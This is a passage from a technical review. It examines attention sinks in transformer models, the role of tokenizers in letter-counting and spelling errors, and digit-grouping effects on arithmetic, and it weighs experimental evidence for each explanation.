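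Xiao and colleagues tested this remedy by training three 160-million-parameter models from scratch. One had ordinary softmax, one had the extra 1, and one had a learned token at the start of every training text. The third model needed only its learned token in the cache to reach a perplexity of 18.01. The model with the extra 1 still depended on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 with none of them cached, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four.

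So loosening the sum rule did not by itself remove the model's sinks, possibly because a fixed 1 is too small. Against 1,000 tokens with scores of 0, it absorbs only about a thousandth of the attention, and a head can give those tokens almost no attention only by pushing all 1,000 scores far below zero. A learned token can absorb more because it can have a high score.

### How a token becomes a sink

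In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues trained a series of 60-million-parameter models to find out which conditions produce sinks. They measured the share of heads that give the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. This share can be very high in released models (99% in the base version of Llama 3 8B). It was 18% in their own standard model, where sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps. The table shows what happened when they changed the attention mechanism and retrained.

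| Attention mechanism | Heads with a sink on the first token, % | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax with RoPE | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Ordinary softmax, no positional encoding | 20.4 | 3.81 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.0 | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra learned value only | 17.5 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid function, weights free to add up to anything | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid function, weights rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2 | 3.74 |

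The last two rows differ only in the sum rule, and the sink appears only when the rule is present. Few explanations in this field have been tested by this kind of controlled retraining. The result held at one billion parameters, where removing the rule cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss only from 3.07 to 3.10. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks stem "at least partially" from the sum rule.

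The third row shows that a sink has to attract attention while contributing almost nothing to the output. When the model had an extra key with an empty value, 73% of heads used it as their sink and none used the first token. Gu and colleagues then made the extra value longer, so that attending to it would disturb the output. At the longest setting of one version, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key and 26% had gone back to the first token. The learned key also worked where Miller's fixed 1 had failed, which fits the idea that the 1 was too weak.

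The first token becomes the attention sink partly because of the training data. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training text, that token became the sink. Replacing the first token of each text with a random one did not weaken the sink.

In trained models, attention sinks occur together with massive activations, which are a few numbers in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector becomes much longer than the others from about the second layer onward, but its key and value vectors are unusually short. The token still gets a high attention score because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

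*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how sinks form in a common transformer design. A few early feedforward blocks strongly amplify any token whose vector points in a particular direction, and the residual connections carry the resulting massive activations, or spikes, through the later layers. Before each attention block, a normalization step rescales every vector. In a vector with spikes, this shrinks all the other values, so the vectors of these tokens become nearly identical and produce nearly the same key in every prompt. A sink appears in the heads whose queries align with that key. Spikes can also depend on one another. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that, in the text-and-image models it studied, a spike in the image usually requires attention to the spike in the text. Blocking that attention suppressed the image spike on 75 to 100% of images.

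GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced it in the 124-million-parameter version. Every query includes a learned constant, the query bias. The product of this bias with a token's key adds the same bonus to that token's attention score from every later position. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the embeddings. The first feedforward block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in the coordinates that most affect the bonus. The table gives the average attention weight on the first token after various interventions, measured on 300 texts of 40 tokens.

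| Intervention | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Erase the three columns of the key matrices at the massive activations | 0.367 |
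| Erase three random columns | 0.563 |

The experiment is careful, with controls that rule out the token's identity and general damage to the key matrices as explanations. But without the query bias, the first token still gets about seven times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly, so the bias accounts for only part of the sink.

Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that each part of this circuit is unnecessary for sinks in some other models. Many models without a query bias still have sinks, as did Gu's models without positional encoding. No single mechanism produces all sinks, so a repair that works by cutting a circuit in one model may do nothing in another.

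Sinks can also form later in the network. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 11 model families and found what they call secondary sinks in the Qwen models, among others, but not in CodeLlama. In DeepSeek-14B, some uninformative tokens thousands of places into a text behave normally until layer 22, where the feedforward block turns their vectors toward the first token's. Secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers and arise where the sink on the first token is weakest. They were weak or absent in small base models and became more prominent after training on mathematics. Wong and colleagues leave open whether secondary sinks affect what a model can do.

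### What sinks do for a model

Every attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers the vectors can become hard to tell apart. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks protect models from this. A head that puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero barely changes the other tokens' vectors.

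Barbero and colleagues' clearest example is a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest in the sentence and the marker's is the shortest, so the head is active after an apostrophe and resting otherwise. In another test, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the vectors of other tokens. It spread much more when they removed the opening marker.

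The account predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, holding the total number of tokens constant. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and the number rose with text length until it leveled off. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment because the three models differ in more than size.

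Removing the opening marker from a model that had always seen it in training eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. On average, the model then gave the correct next token about 130 times less probability. This doesn't establish that models need sinks, because the damage could come from the unfamiliar input as well as from the missing sink. Gu's sigmoid models, which never had sinks, predicted text about as well as the ordinary ones. Both results make sense if a head needs a way to switch itself off, and a sink is how it does so under softmax.

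*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this idea for an artificial task. Each sequence begins with a marker that has no content, contains one trigger token at a random place, and otherwise consists of tokens with random content. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all tokens so far except the marker, and at every other position it must output zero.

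For a single softmax attention layer, the theorem covers any fixed sequence length of at least four. For any two small numbers ε and δ, if the network's worst-case error is low enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ its attention weight on the marker is at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the layer leaves 20% of its attention weight on ordinary tokens at positions where the output must be zero. The layer's value matrix must then erase those tokens' content so that they contribute nothing. But the layer uses the same matrix at the trigger, where computing the average requires that content. Both requirements can be met only if the layer moves nearly all its attention weight to the marker whenever there is no trigger.

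The result is weaker for deeper networks, where it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one or more positions. The theorems also cover only stacks of attention layers, without feedforward blocks or residual connections. Ran-Milo also shows that a layer whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the marker. The proof therefore establishes that this on-off behavior requires a sink under softmax, but not that language as a whole requires the behavior. Heads like the one in Gemma do suggest that models use it.

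### Taking the sink away

If heads use sinks as an off switch, a model with a different off switch shouldn't develop sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at a realistic scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They added a gate that multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. A gate value of 0.02 reduces the output to a fiftieth, whichever tokens the head attended to.

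With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. In a comparison of two 1.7-billion-parameter models, both trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gated model scored slightly higher, with 59.6 against 59.1 on MMLU and 70.2 against 69.1 on grade-school math problems. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the gated model's feedforward blocks to keep the number of parameters equal. The gains don't show that the sinks had been harmful, because the gate also makes each head's computation more flexible, and they credit part of the improvement to that.

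OpenAI took a more modest approach in its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, which Xiao wrote when the models came out in August 2025, each head has one learned number in its softmax that lets it attend to nothing. This is Miller's remedy with an adjustable size. If the number acts as a score of 5, nine tokens with scores of 0 together get only 6% of the attention. The design moves the sink outside the text but keeps its function.

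Removing one kind of sink can encourage another. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They distinguish sinks that do nothing from sinks that broadcast, which have a value vector of ordinary length and add the same information to every patch. The two kinds look alike on a map of attention weights, but setting the value vector to zero made almost no difference for do-nothing sinks and a large difference for broadcast sinks.

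They then trained a vision model with and without Qiu's gate. The gate reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate channel for shared information and a penalty for sending it through attention reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. Counting sinks is a poor way to judge a model, because the variant with the fewest broadcast sinks, which had the channel but no gate, was also the worst at recognizing images, with an accuracy of 54.9% compared with 60.2% for the unmodified model.

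It is uncertain whether language models respond to the gate in the same way. Qiu's headline figure covers only the first token, so it could miss sinks at other tokens. In the final layer, the gate strengthened the tendency to attend to single tokens.

### A test in image generators

Most of the evidence that attention sinks matter comes from models that read text from left to right. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether sinks also matter in Stable Diffusion 3, which has no causal mask and refines a whole image from random noise over many steps. For each head and step, they blocked the position that received the most attention. That position was almost never the first and nearly always belonged to the text prompt.

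Blocking the top position in a middle layer cut its share of attention from 9.5% to nearly zero. Across 553 prompts, the standard score for how well an image matches its prompt changed by −0.0005, within the 0.002 margin that Wu and Summa treat as negligible. Blocking it in three layers at once changed the score by +0.0009. Scores that predict human preferences didn't change.

The images did change. In a more aggressive version of the test, blocking the top position for all heads altered the image about six times as much as blocking a random one. When Wu and Summa blocked 10 or 50 positions, blocking sinks also affected one of the preference scores more than blocking random positions did, but it had no greater effect on the match with the prompt.

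The claim that a model depends on its sinks therefore needs qualification for this architecture. The comparison has limits, because a position with 9.5% of the attention is a much weaker sink than a first token with 46.7%. Wu and Summa also point out that matching an image to a prompt may never require the on-off behavior in Ran-Milo's proof. They blocked sinks only in trained models, so sinks could still matter during training.

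### Which failures go away with the sink

The claim that dropping the sink tokens causes collapse in streaming is *confirmed*, since putting them back restored performance in all four model families. Gu's retraining experiments also support the underlying claim about softmax.

A model that has to repeat one word many times may eventually switch to unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) linked this to attention sinks in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. Gu and colleagues had already found that when the input was a single repeated token, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 97% on ordinary text to zero in Mistral-7B, and from 99% to zero in Llama 3 8B. In models with RoPE, identical tokens from the start of a text onward end up with identical vectors, because averaging copies of the same vector changes nothing. All of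 them then have massive activations, and the sink spreads over the whole input.

Removing the sink can't fix this failure, which occurs when the sink on the first token has broken down. GPT-2 is a useful comparison because its position vectors keep repeated tokens distinguishable, and 62% of heads in its largest version kept their sink. If losing the sink causes the drift into unrelated text, GPT-2 should be less prone to it than Llama under the same test. The measurements by Gu and colleagues support only the first step of the explanation, that repetition breaks down the sink. The explanation remains *unresolved* because no test has yet separated the effect of losing the sink from other effects of an unusual input.

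Developers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. With 8 bits there are 256 levels. If a set of numbers lies between −2 and 2, the levels can be 0.016 apart. If one number is 1,000, the levels have to be almost 8 apart, and the ordinary numbers all round to zero. Massive activations cause this kind of error, and because they usually come with sinks, sinks have been blamed for it.

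Attention sinks can occur without massive activations. In Gu's models with an extra learned key, most heads still had a sink, at the extra key, but there were no massive activations. MIT HAN Lab also describes a method called CushionCache that makes quantization more accurate by *adding* specially designed sink tokens at the start of the prompt, which reduces the extreme values. The explanation is therefore *refined*, with the failure now attributed to the massive activations that tend to accompany sinks rather than to the sinks themselves. MIT HAN Lab also speculates that the learned sinks in OpenAI's open models help them tolerate 4-bit storage. That is less certain, because OpenAI applied the 4-bit format to the weights, while the extreme values occur in the activations.

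*Neglect of mid-prompt text.* A sink at the start of the prompt is blamed for taking attention away from the middle, but it takes attention away from all the other tokens too. Within a head, the ratio between the weights of two tokens depends only on their own scores. If one token scores 2 points more than another, it gets e², or about 7.4, times as much attention, whether a sink absorbs 94% of the total or none of it. A sink on the first token therefore can't by itself make a head prefer the last document to the tenth. It doesn't help the first document much either, because the sink is typically an opening marker whose value vector is close to zero.

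Llama 2 gives another reason to doubt that attention sinks explain why models favor the start of the prompt. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 93% of heads in the 7-billion-parameter chat model and 91% in the 13-billion-parameter one. But when Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2, only the larger of these two sizes favored the start.

Removing the sink does seem to help with long prompts in general. Qiu and colleagues report that their gated models gained more than 10 points on RULER, a collection of long-prompt tasks, on texts longer than those in their training. But a total score doesn't show whether the gain came from the middle of the prompt, and the gate changed more than the sink. The explanation is *unresolved*, and the simple version of it is unlikely. Qiu's paired models would make a good test because they had the same training data and differ mainly in the gate. Researchers could give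 both models the 20-document task and check whether the gated model's accuracy is more even across positions.

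## Letter counting and the tokenizer

In 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, gave a wrong answer when users asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The question became the standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for language models. The popular explanation is that models miscount letters because their input doesn't contain letters. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry" and replaces each piece with a number, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two r's.

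On this account, a model can answer only if it has learned the spelling of each token from its training text. It then has to count the r's in each token (none in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry") and add them up. A model may fail because it doesn't know the letters, which would be an effect of the tokenizer, or because it knows them but counts badly. Much of the disagreement about letter counting comes from experiments that test both abilities at once.

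### Splitting words into letters

Outsiders can't replace a commercial model's tokenizer, but they can influence how it splits text by typing separators between letters. Zhang, Cao and You did this in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), using GPT-4o-mini and random strings of a's and b's. Tokenizers typically group an unbroken string into tokens of two to four letters. Spaces or commas put the letters in separate tokens, though each letter often shares its token with a separator. Using quotation marks and commas together gives every letter its own token. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 strings for which the model counted the a's correctly when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step first.

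| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, with reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

The format affects accuracy a great deal when the model reasons first, but hardly at all when it answers directly about a long string. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of layers in a transformer. A running count has to be updated once per item, and a model that answers directly must make all the updates within those layers. A model that writes the count down as it goes can continue for as long as necessary, and its accuracy is then limited by how well it knows the letters. On long unbroken strings, reasoning lowered accuracy from 6.4% to 2.0%, perhaps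 because the model made mistakes about one token after another.

Token boundaries don't explain everything in these results. With quotation marks and commas, the model counted b's in the long strings correctly 70.8% of the time and a's 56.1%, although both letters had their own tokens and the two tasks are mirror images.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion and declared the popular tokenizer explanation refuted. They asked nine models to count how often a given letter appears in a word, using 500 English words. GPT-4o was correct in 82.4% of cases, and the other eight models in 27% to 61%. Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. In a more direct test, they overrode the tokenizer so that a model received the word as single-letter tokens and the rest of the question as usual. None of these changes helped all the models, and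 accuracy mostly stayed about the same or fell.

Giving single letters to trained models is a weak test of the tokenizer explanation, because the models learned to read text in the usual tokens. If training on those tokens keeps a model from learning to work with letters, the model will also do badly when it suddenly receives single letters. Poor performance is therefore expected whether the explanation is right or wrong. To find out how the tokenizer affects letter counting, researchers have to change it before training.

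Xu and Ma partly answer this objection with another experiment, in which they spelled out film reviews and Twitter messages letter by letter. The models still judged the sentiment almost as well as before, so they can evidently make sense of single-letter input. But they can judge a review by recognizing the words that the letters form, which doesn't require keeping track of how often each letter occurs.

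The two sets of results also conflict less than their conclusions do. When GPT-4o-mini answered directly about strings of 20 to 30 letters, giving each letter its own token raised its accuracy only from 15.1% to 15.8%. That comparison alone might also have led someone to conclude that the tokenizer was irrelevant.

### Which words models get wrong

A different approach is to leave the input alone and look for patterns in the errors. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. A model failed on a word if it got any of the counts wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

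Errors had almost no correlation with how common a word was. Their correlation with the number of tokens was between 0.14 and 0.30, depending on the model. The best predictor was the number of repeated letters, which is the length of the word minus the number of different letters in it. "Strawberry" has ten letters and eight different ones, so it scores 2. This score's correlation with errors was between 0.45 and 0.72. Fu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the counting and that tokenization is not the fundamental issue.

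Neither half of this conclusion follows. The number of tokens in a word is a poor measure of how much the tokenizer might interfere with letter counting. A single-token word hides all its letters, while a word split into five tokens may reveal more of them but requires adding up more partial counts. These two effects could largely cancel out.

Errors could correlate with repeated letters even if the model does no counting. A model that answers 1 for every letter it recognizes in a word will get only the repeated letters wrong. Repeated letters would also be hard if the popular explanation were right, because a model may have learned that "berry" contains an r without having learned that it contains two.

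In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) offer a partial resolution based on a much larger test that separates counting letters from locating them. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large collection of text, with equal numbers of each length. Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had to answer with only a number. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the average correlation between a correct answer and each of four properties of the question. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

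| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token containing the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3 | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | – |
| Count the different letters | 48.0 | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | – |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6 | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4 | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

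The number of tokens hardly predicts whether a model will count a letter correctly. Errors are more likely when the letter occurs many times, in line with the earlier finding on repeated letters. For locating a letter, the length of the token that contains it matters more. This makes sense because finding an r in "berry" requires knowing the order of the letters inside the token, and a longer token has more positions where the letter could be.

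The relation is modest, though. In GPT-4o, the most accurate of the seven models, token length correlated with accuracy more strongly than any other property tested, at −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last. That accounts for only 6 or 7% of the variation in its answers. In most of the other models, another property predicted accuracy better. Long tokens also tend to occur in long words, although in GPT-4o word length was a weaker predictor than token length.

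The high score for counting a given letter may also overstate the models' counting ability. In words of 4 to 10 characters, most letters occur only once, so a model that always answers 1 will often be right.

More fundamentally, all seven models use the same family of tokenizers, which merge frequent sequences of characters into tokens. The correlations can therefore show whether it matters *how* a tokenizer splits a word, but not what would happen if the model received letters instead. If tokens make the letters in every word harder to count by about the same amount, the number of tokens won't correlate with errors, even if the tokenizer is their main cause. Fu and colleagues' correlations have the same limit.

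### Training on bytes from the start

Controlled retraining removes this limit. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained two families of models from scratch, each in five sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. One family took ordinary subword tokens (words and pieces of words) as input, from a vocabulary of about 49,000. The other took bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter is one byte, so these models received "strawberry" as ten separate letters. At each size, both families trained on about the same amount of text.

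Both then received further training that included letter tasks, and the researchers tested them on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing. For example, the model must add an "l" after every "t" in "little". The benchmark also includes the same tasks with random strings of letters in place of words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Subword 200M, words | Subword 3B, words | Subword 3B, random strings | Byte 200M, words |
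|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 51.7 | 81.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Insert letters | 17.3 | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.7 |
| Delete letters | 24.1 | 41.1 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Replace letters | 17.2 | 32.0 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Swap letters | 4.0 | 18.0 | 89.5 | 99.5 |

The byte models scored between 99 and 100% on each of these tasks at every size. The subword models failed at most letter edits in real words, despite training on the same kinds of task. The largest subword model scored at least 98% at inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping whole words in a sentence, so the failures did not come from trouble with the instructions.

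The random strings are especially informative because they test the same model on the same operation. A string like "bdj" is unlikely to match a long token, so the tokenizer probably splits it into very small pieces, and the model receives most of its letters separately. The 3-billion-parameter subword model swapped letters correctly in 89.5% of random strings but only 18.0% of words. It had learned to swap letters but not how its tokens are spelled. Length may explain some of the difference if the random strings were shorter than the words.

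The comparison has two flaws, but neither seems able to explain such a large difference. First, a byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text, so it uses more computation than a subword model of the same size. But the smallest byte model beat the largest subword model on all five tasks, even though the subword model took several times as much computation to train. Second, the training recipe had two additions for the byte models only. One averages groups of four neighboring bytes during the first 30% of training, and the other gives the model extra information about sequences of five to eight bytes. Both help a model handle groups of letters, which it doesn't need to do to edit a single letter.

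CUTE doesn't ask models to count letters, however, so the experiment's strong result applies to spelling and editing, and it didn't test the claim about "strawberry". A simple way to test that claim would be to ask the same pairs of models to count letters, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

### How much is practice?

A second study suggests that bytes have a much smaller effect. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter subword model, into one that reads and writes bytes. They kept its large transformer and replaced its input and output layers with small networks, which combine bytes into patches for the transformer and turn the results back into bytes.

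The training text for the conversion included about 75 million tokens of spelling and letter-editing exercises, or 0.04% of the total. None of the exercise words appeared in the test. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of using bytes, the researchers also trained the original Olmo 3 further on the same mixture. The table shows percentage scores on CUTE and on EXECUTE, a similar test in several languages.

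| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3 with the same extra training | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo, which reads bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |

On CUTE, Olmo 3 scores 56.9 and Bolmo scores 78.6, a gain of 21.7 points. Extra training alone raised the score to 72.9, which accounts for 16.0 points, or 74% of the gain, and the change to bytes added the other 5.7. On EXECUTE, the extra training added 14.1 points and the change to bytes added 2.4. Someone who compared only Olmo 3 with Bolmo would have credited the tokenizer with a gain that came mostly from the training text.

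This division depends on the order of the two changes, because it measures what the exercises do for a subword model and then what bytes add. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that byte models did not acquire the skill in such short training without the exercises, so starting with bytes would give a different answer. Three earlier byte models of similar size, also trained without the exercises, scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, below the original Olmo 3. Access to letters is therefore not enough. A model also needs training that rewards using them, which longer training on ordinary text may eventually provide.

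Bytes made much more difference in Wang and colleagues' study than in Bolmo's, partly because Wang and colleagues trained their models on bytes from the beginning. Bolmo's transformer was first trained on subword tokens, and it still mostly processed patches that imitate those tokens. Bolmo also kept Olmo 3's old embedding table as an additional input. Its 5.7-point gain therefore probably understates what a model could gain from reading bytes throughout.

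The scores also average over different tasks. CUTE includes edits to whole words, which subword models already handle well, and these reduce the average difference. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the average difference at 3 billion parameters was 19 points, but the difference on swapping letters was 82.

Olmo 3 was also larger than any model in that experiment, and larger subword models spell better. The subword models' accuracy at spelling out words rose from 51.7% at 200 million parameters to 81.8% at 3 billion. Because of the tokenizer, a model has to learn the spelling of each token separately, and both size and practice help it do so.

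### Does the model know the answer and suppress it?

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, propose that letter-counting errors come from the last layers of the network rather than the tokenizer. They argue that models often compute the correct count internally, but that a few components near the output then suppress it in favor of a wrong one.

The models tested came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. They had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the base models scored close to that. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the options. Nearly always answering 1 could produce a strong correlation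 between repeated letters and errors without any counting.

The researchers then trained a linear probe for each letter to predict its count from the models' activations. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers. Probes for single tokens exceeded 90% in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, even though they were tested only on tokens absent from their training data. This is good evidence that the models encode a lot about the spelling of their tokens. But in Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

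It is less certain that the model itself contains a correct count. If an activation contains separate signals for the letters in each part of a word, a linear probe can add them up even if the model never does. Datta and colleagues also skipped the usual comparison with a probe trained on randomized data, which they considered unnecessary because no word occurred in both the training and the test data. That rules out memorizing whole words, but "blueberry" in one set and "strawberry" in the other may end in the same token, and a probe could learn that words ending in "berry" tend to have at least two r's.

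The researchers looked for suppression with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activations from earlier layers to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's eventual answer. The difference grew sharply near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the difference and the last feedforward block added about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feedforward block added about 7.5 points and the attention heads added almost nothing.

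The difference can grow without suppression. Suppose the correct count is 3 and the model answers 1. Halfway through the network, the logit lens might give 2% to "1" and 1% to "3", a difference of 1 point. If the final probabilities are 55% and 20%, the difference has grown to 35 points, but the probability of the correct answer has also risen twentyfold. The researchers used only prompts that the model got wrong, so the difference had to be positive at the end. To demonstrate suppression, they would need to show that the correct count was ahead at some layer and then lost probability.

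Their patching experiments don't fill this gap, partly because of how they selected the prompts. They paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one that had a different count, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada". They kept a pair only if the clean prompt gave the correct count a higher logit than the average of its two main rivals, and this advantage was more than 0.5 larger than with the corrupted prompt. This rule avoids dividing by a number close to zero when computing the patching score. But it also excludes the prompts where the model most clearly favored a wrong answer, which are the failures the explanation is about. If a model nearly always answers 1, many of the remaining pairs will be ones where 1 happens to be correct.

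Within these pairs, no attention head stood out as carrying letter information. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B lowered the score by 10 to 15%. Datta and colleagues interpret this as a trace of suppression but concede that patching is the less precise method for finding it. A more direct test would be to ablate the late components and see whether the models begin to count correctly. If they only switch from one default answer to another, there was no correct count to suppress. The suppression explanation is *unresolved* until someone shows that accuracy rises.

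### Current models, and a verdict for each task

None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, but indirect evidence suggests that those models should rarely miscount the letters in a single word. GPT-4o solved all of Xu and Ma's letter tasks in 2024 when it reasoned step by step, and Python programs written by coding models also solved them perfectly. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, and many can run code. Their developers may also have added spelling exercises to the training text, and they would not need many, since a small number improved Olmo 3. None of these remedies changes the tokenizer, so a correct answer about "strawberry" from a new model is weak evidence about why the old ones failed. Long strings may remain difficult without code, as they were for GPT-4o-mini even when it used reasoning and each letter had its own token.

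For spelling and editing words, the tokenizer explanation is *confirmed* in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Changing the models' input removed the failure at all five sizes. The Bolmo results also indicate that training on these tasks can partly offset the tokenizer's disadvantage, and that a byte-level model may still fail without such training.

The tokenizer explanation of counting errors is *refined*. Separating the letters greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's counts when it reasoned step by step, so the tokenizer causes some of the errors. It made little difference to direct answers about long strings, where counting itself seems to be the obstacle. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to errors on ordinary words like "strawberry". The claimed refutation fails because the models had little training on single-letter tokens.

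The tokenizer explanation for errors in finding a letter's position is *unresolved*. Errors are more common with long tokens, especially in GPT-4o, but this is only a correlation among models that all read subword tokens.

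## Arithmetic errors and glitch tokens

Arithmetic tests the tokenizer explanation more cleanly than spelling does, because a user can regroup a number's digits by typing commas. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into threes starting from the left, whereas people group digits from the right. The table shows the same sum grouped both ways.

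| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, each column produces one group of the answer: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. When they are grouped from the left, the first column gives 830 + 352 = 1,182, and a carry from the second makes it 1,183, which is one digit too long for a token. The model has to write 118, then start the next token with the 3 and fill it with two digits from the second column. The tokens are misaligned because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added.

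### Switching the grouping

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each after eight solved examples. They inserted commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right, which works because no token contains both digits and a comma. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

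Commas don't seem to help just because they are common in written numbers, or because they add tokens and so give the model more steps of computation. GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, periods, dollar signs or hash marks in the same places, even though people rarely write numbers like "8#302#080". When Singh and Strouse placed the separators to keep the left-hand grouping, the prompt had just as many tokens, but accuracy didn't recover.

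The errors also occur where the misalignment would cause them. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 was about as accurate with the left-hand grouping as with the other when the answer had the same number of digits as one of the numbers added. When the answer was longer than both, its accuracy with the left-hand grouping was 8.25%. Apart from a few invalid replies, its wrong answers always had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. In the sum above, the fourth digit is the 3 left over from the first column. The number of carries made no clear difference, so the errors weren't simply due to harder sums.

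GPT-3.5 also recovered almost all of its lost accuracy when the examples led it to copy out the problem with commas before answering. Writing only the answer with commas helped less, so accuracy apparently depends on having the numbers in the problem split into aligned groups.

The claim that grouping digits from the left causes errors in long additions is *confirmed* for these models. The gap persisted in later versions of GPT-3.5, was small in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models can partly override the effect, but OpenAI has not published the models' sizes.

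### Training on different number formats

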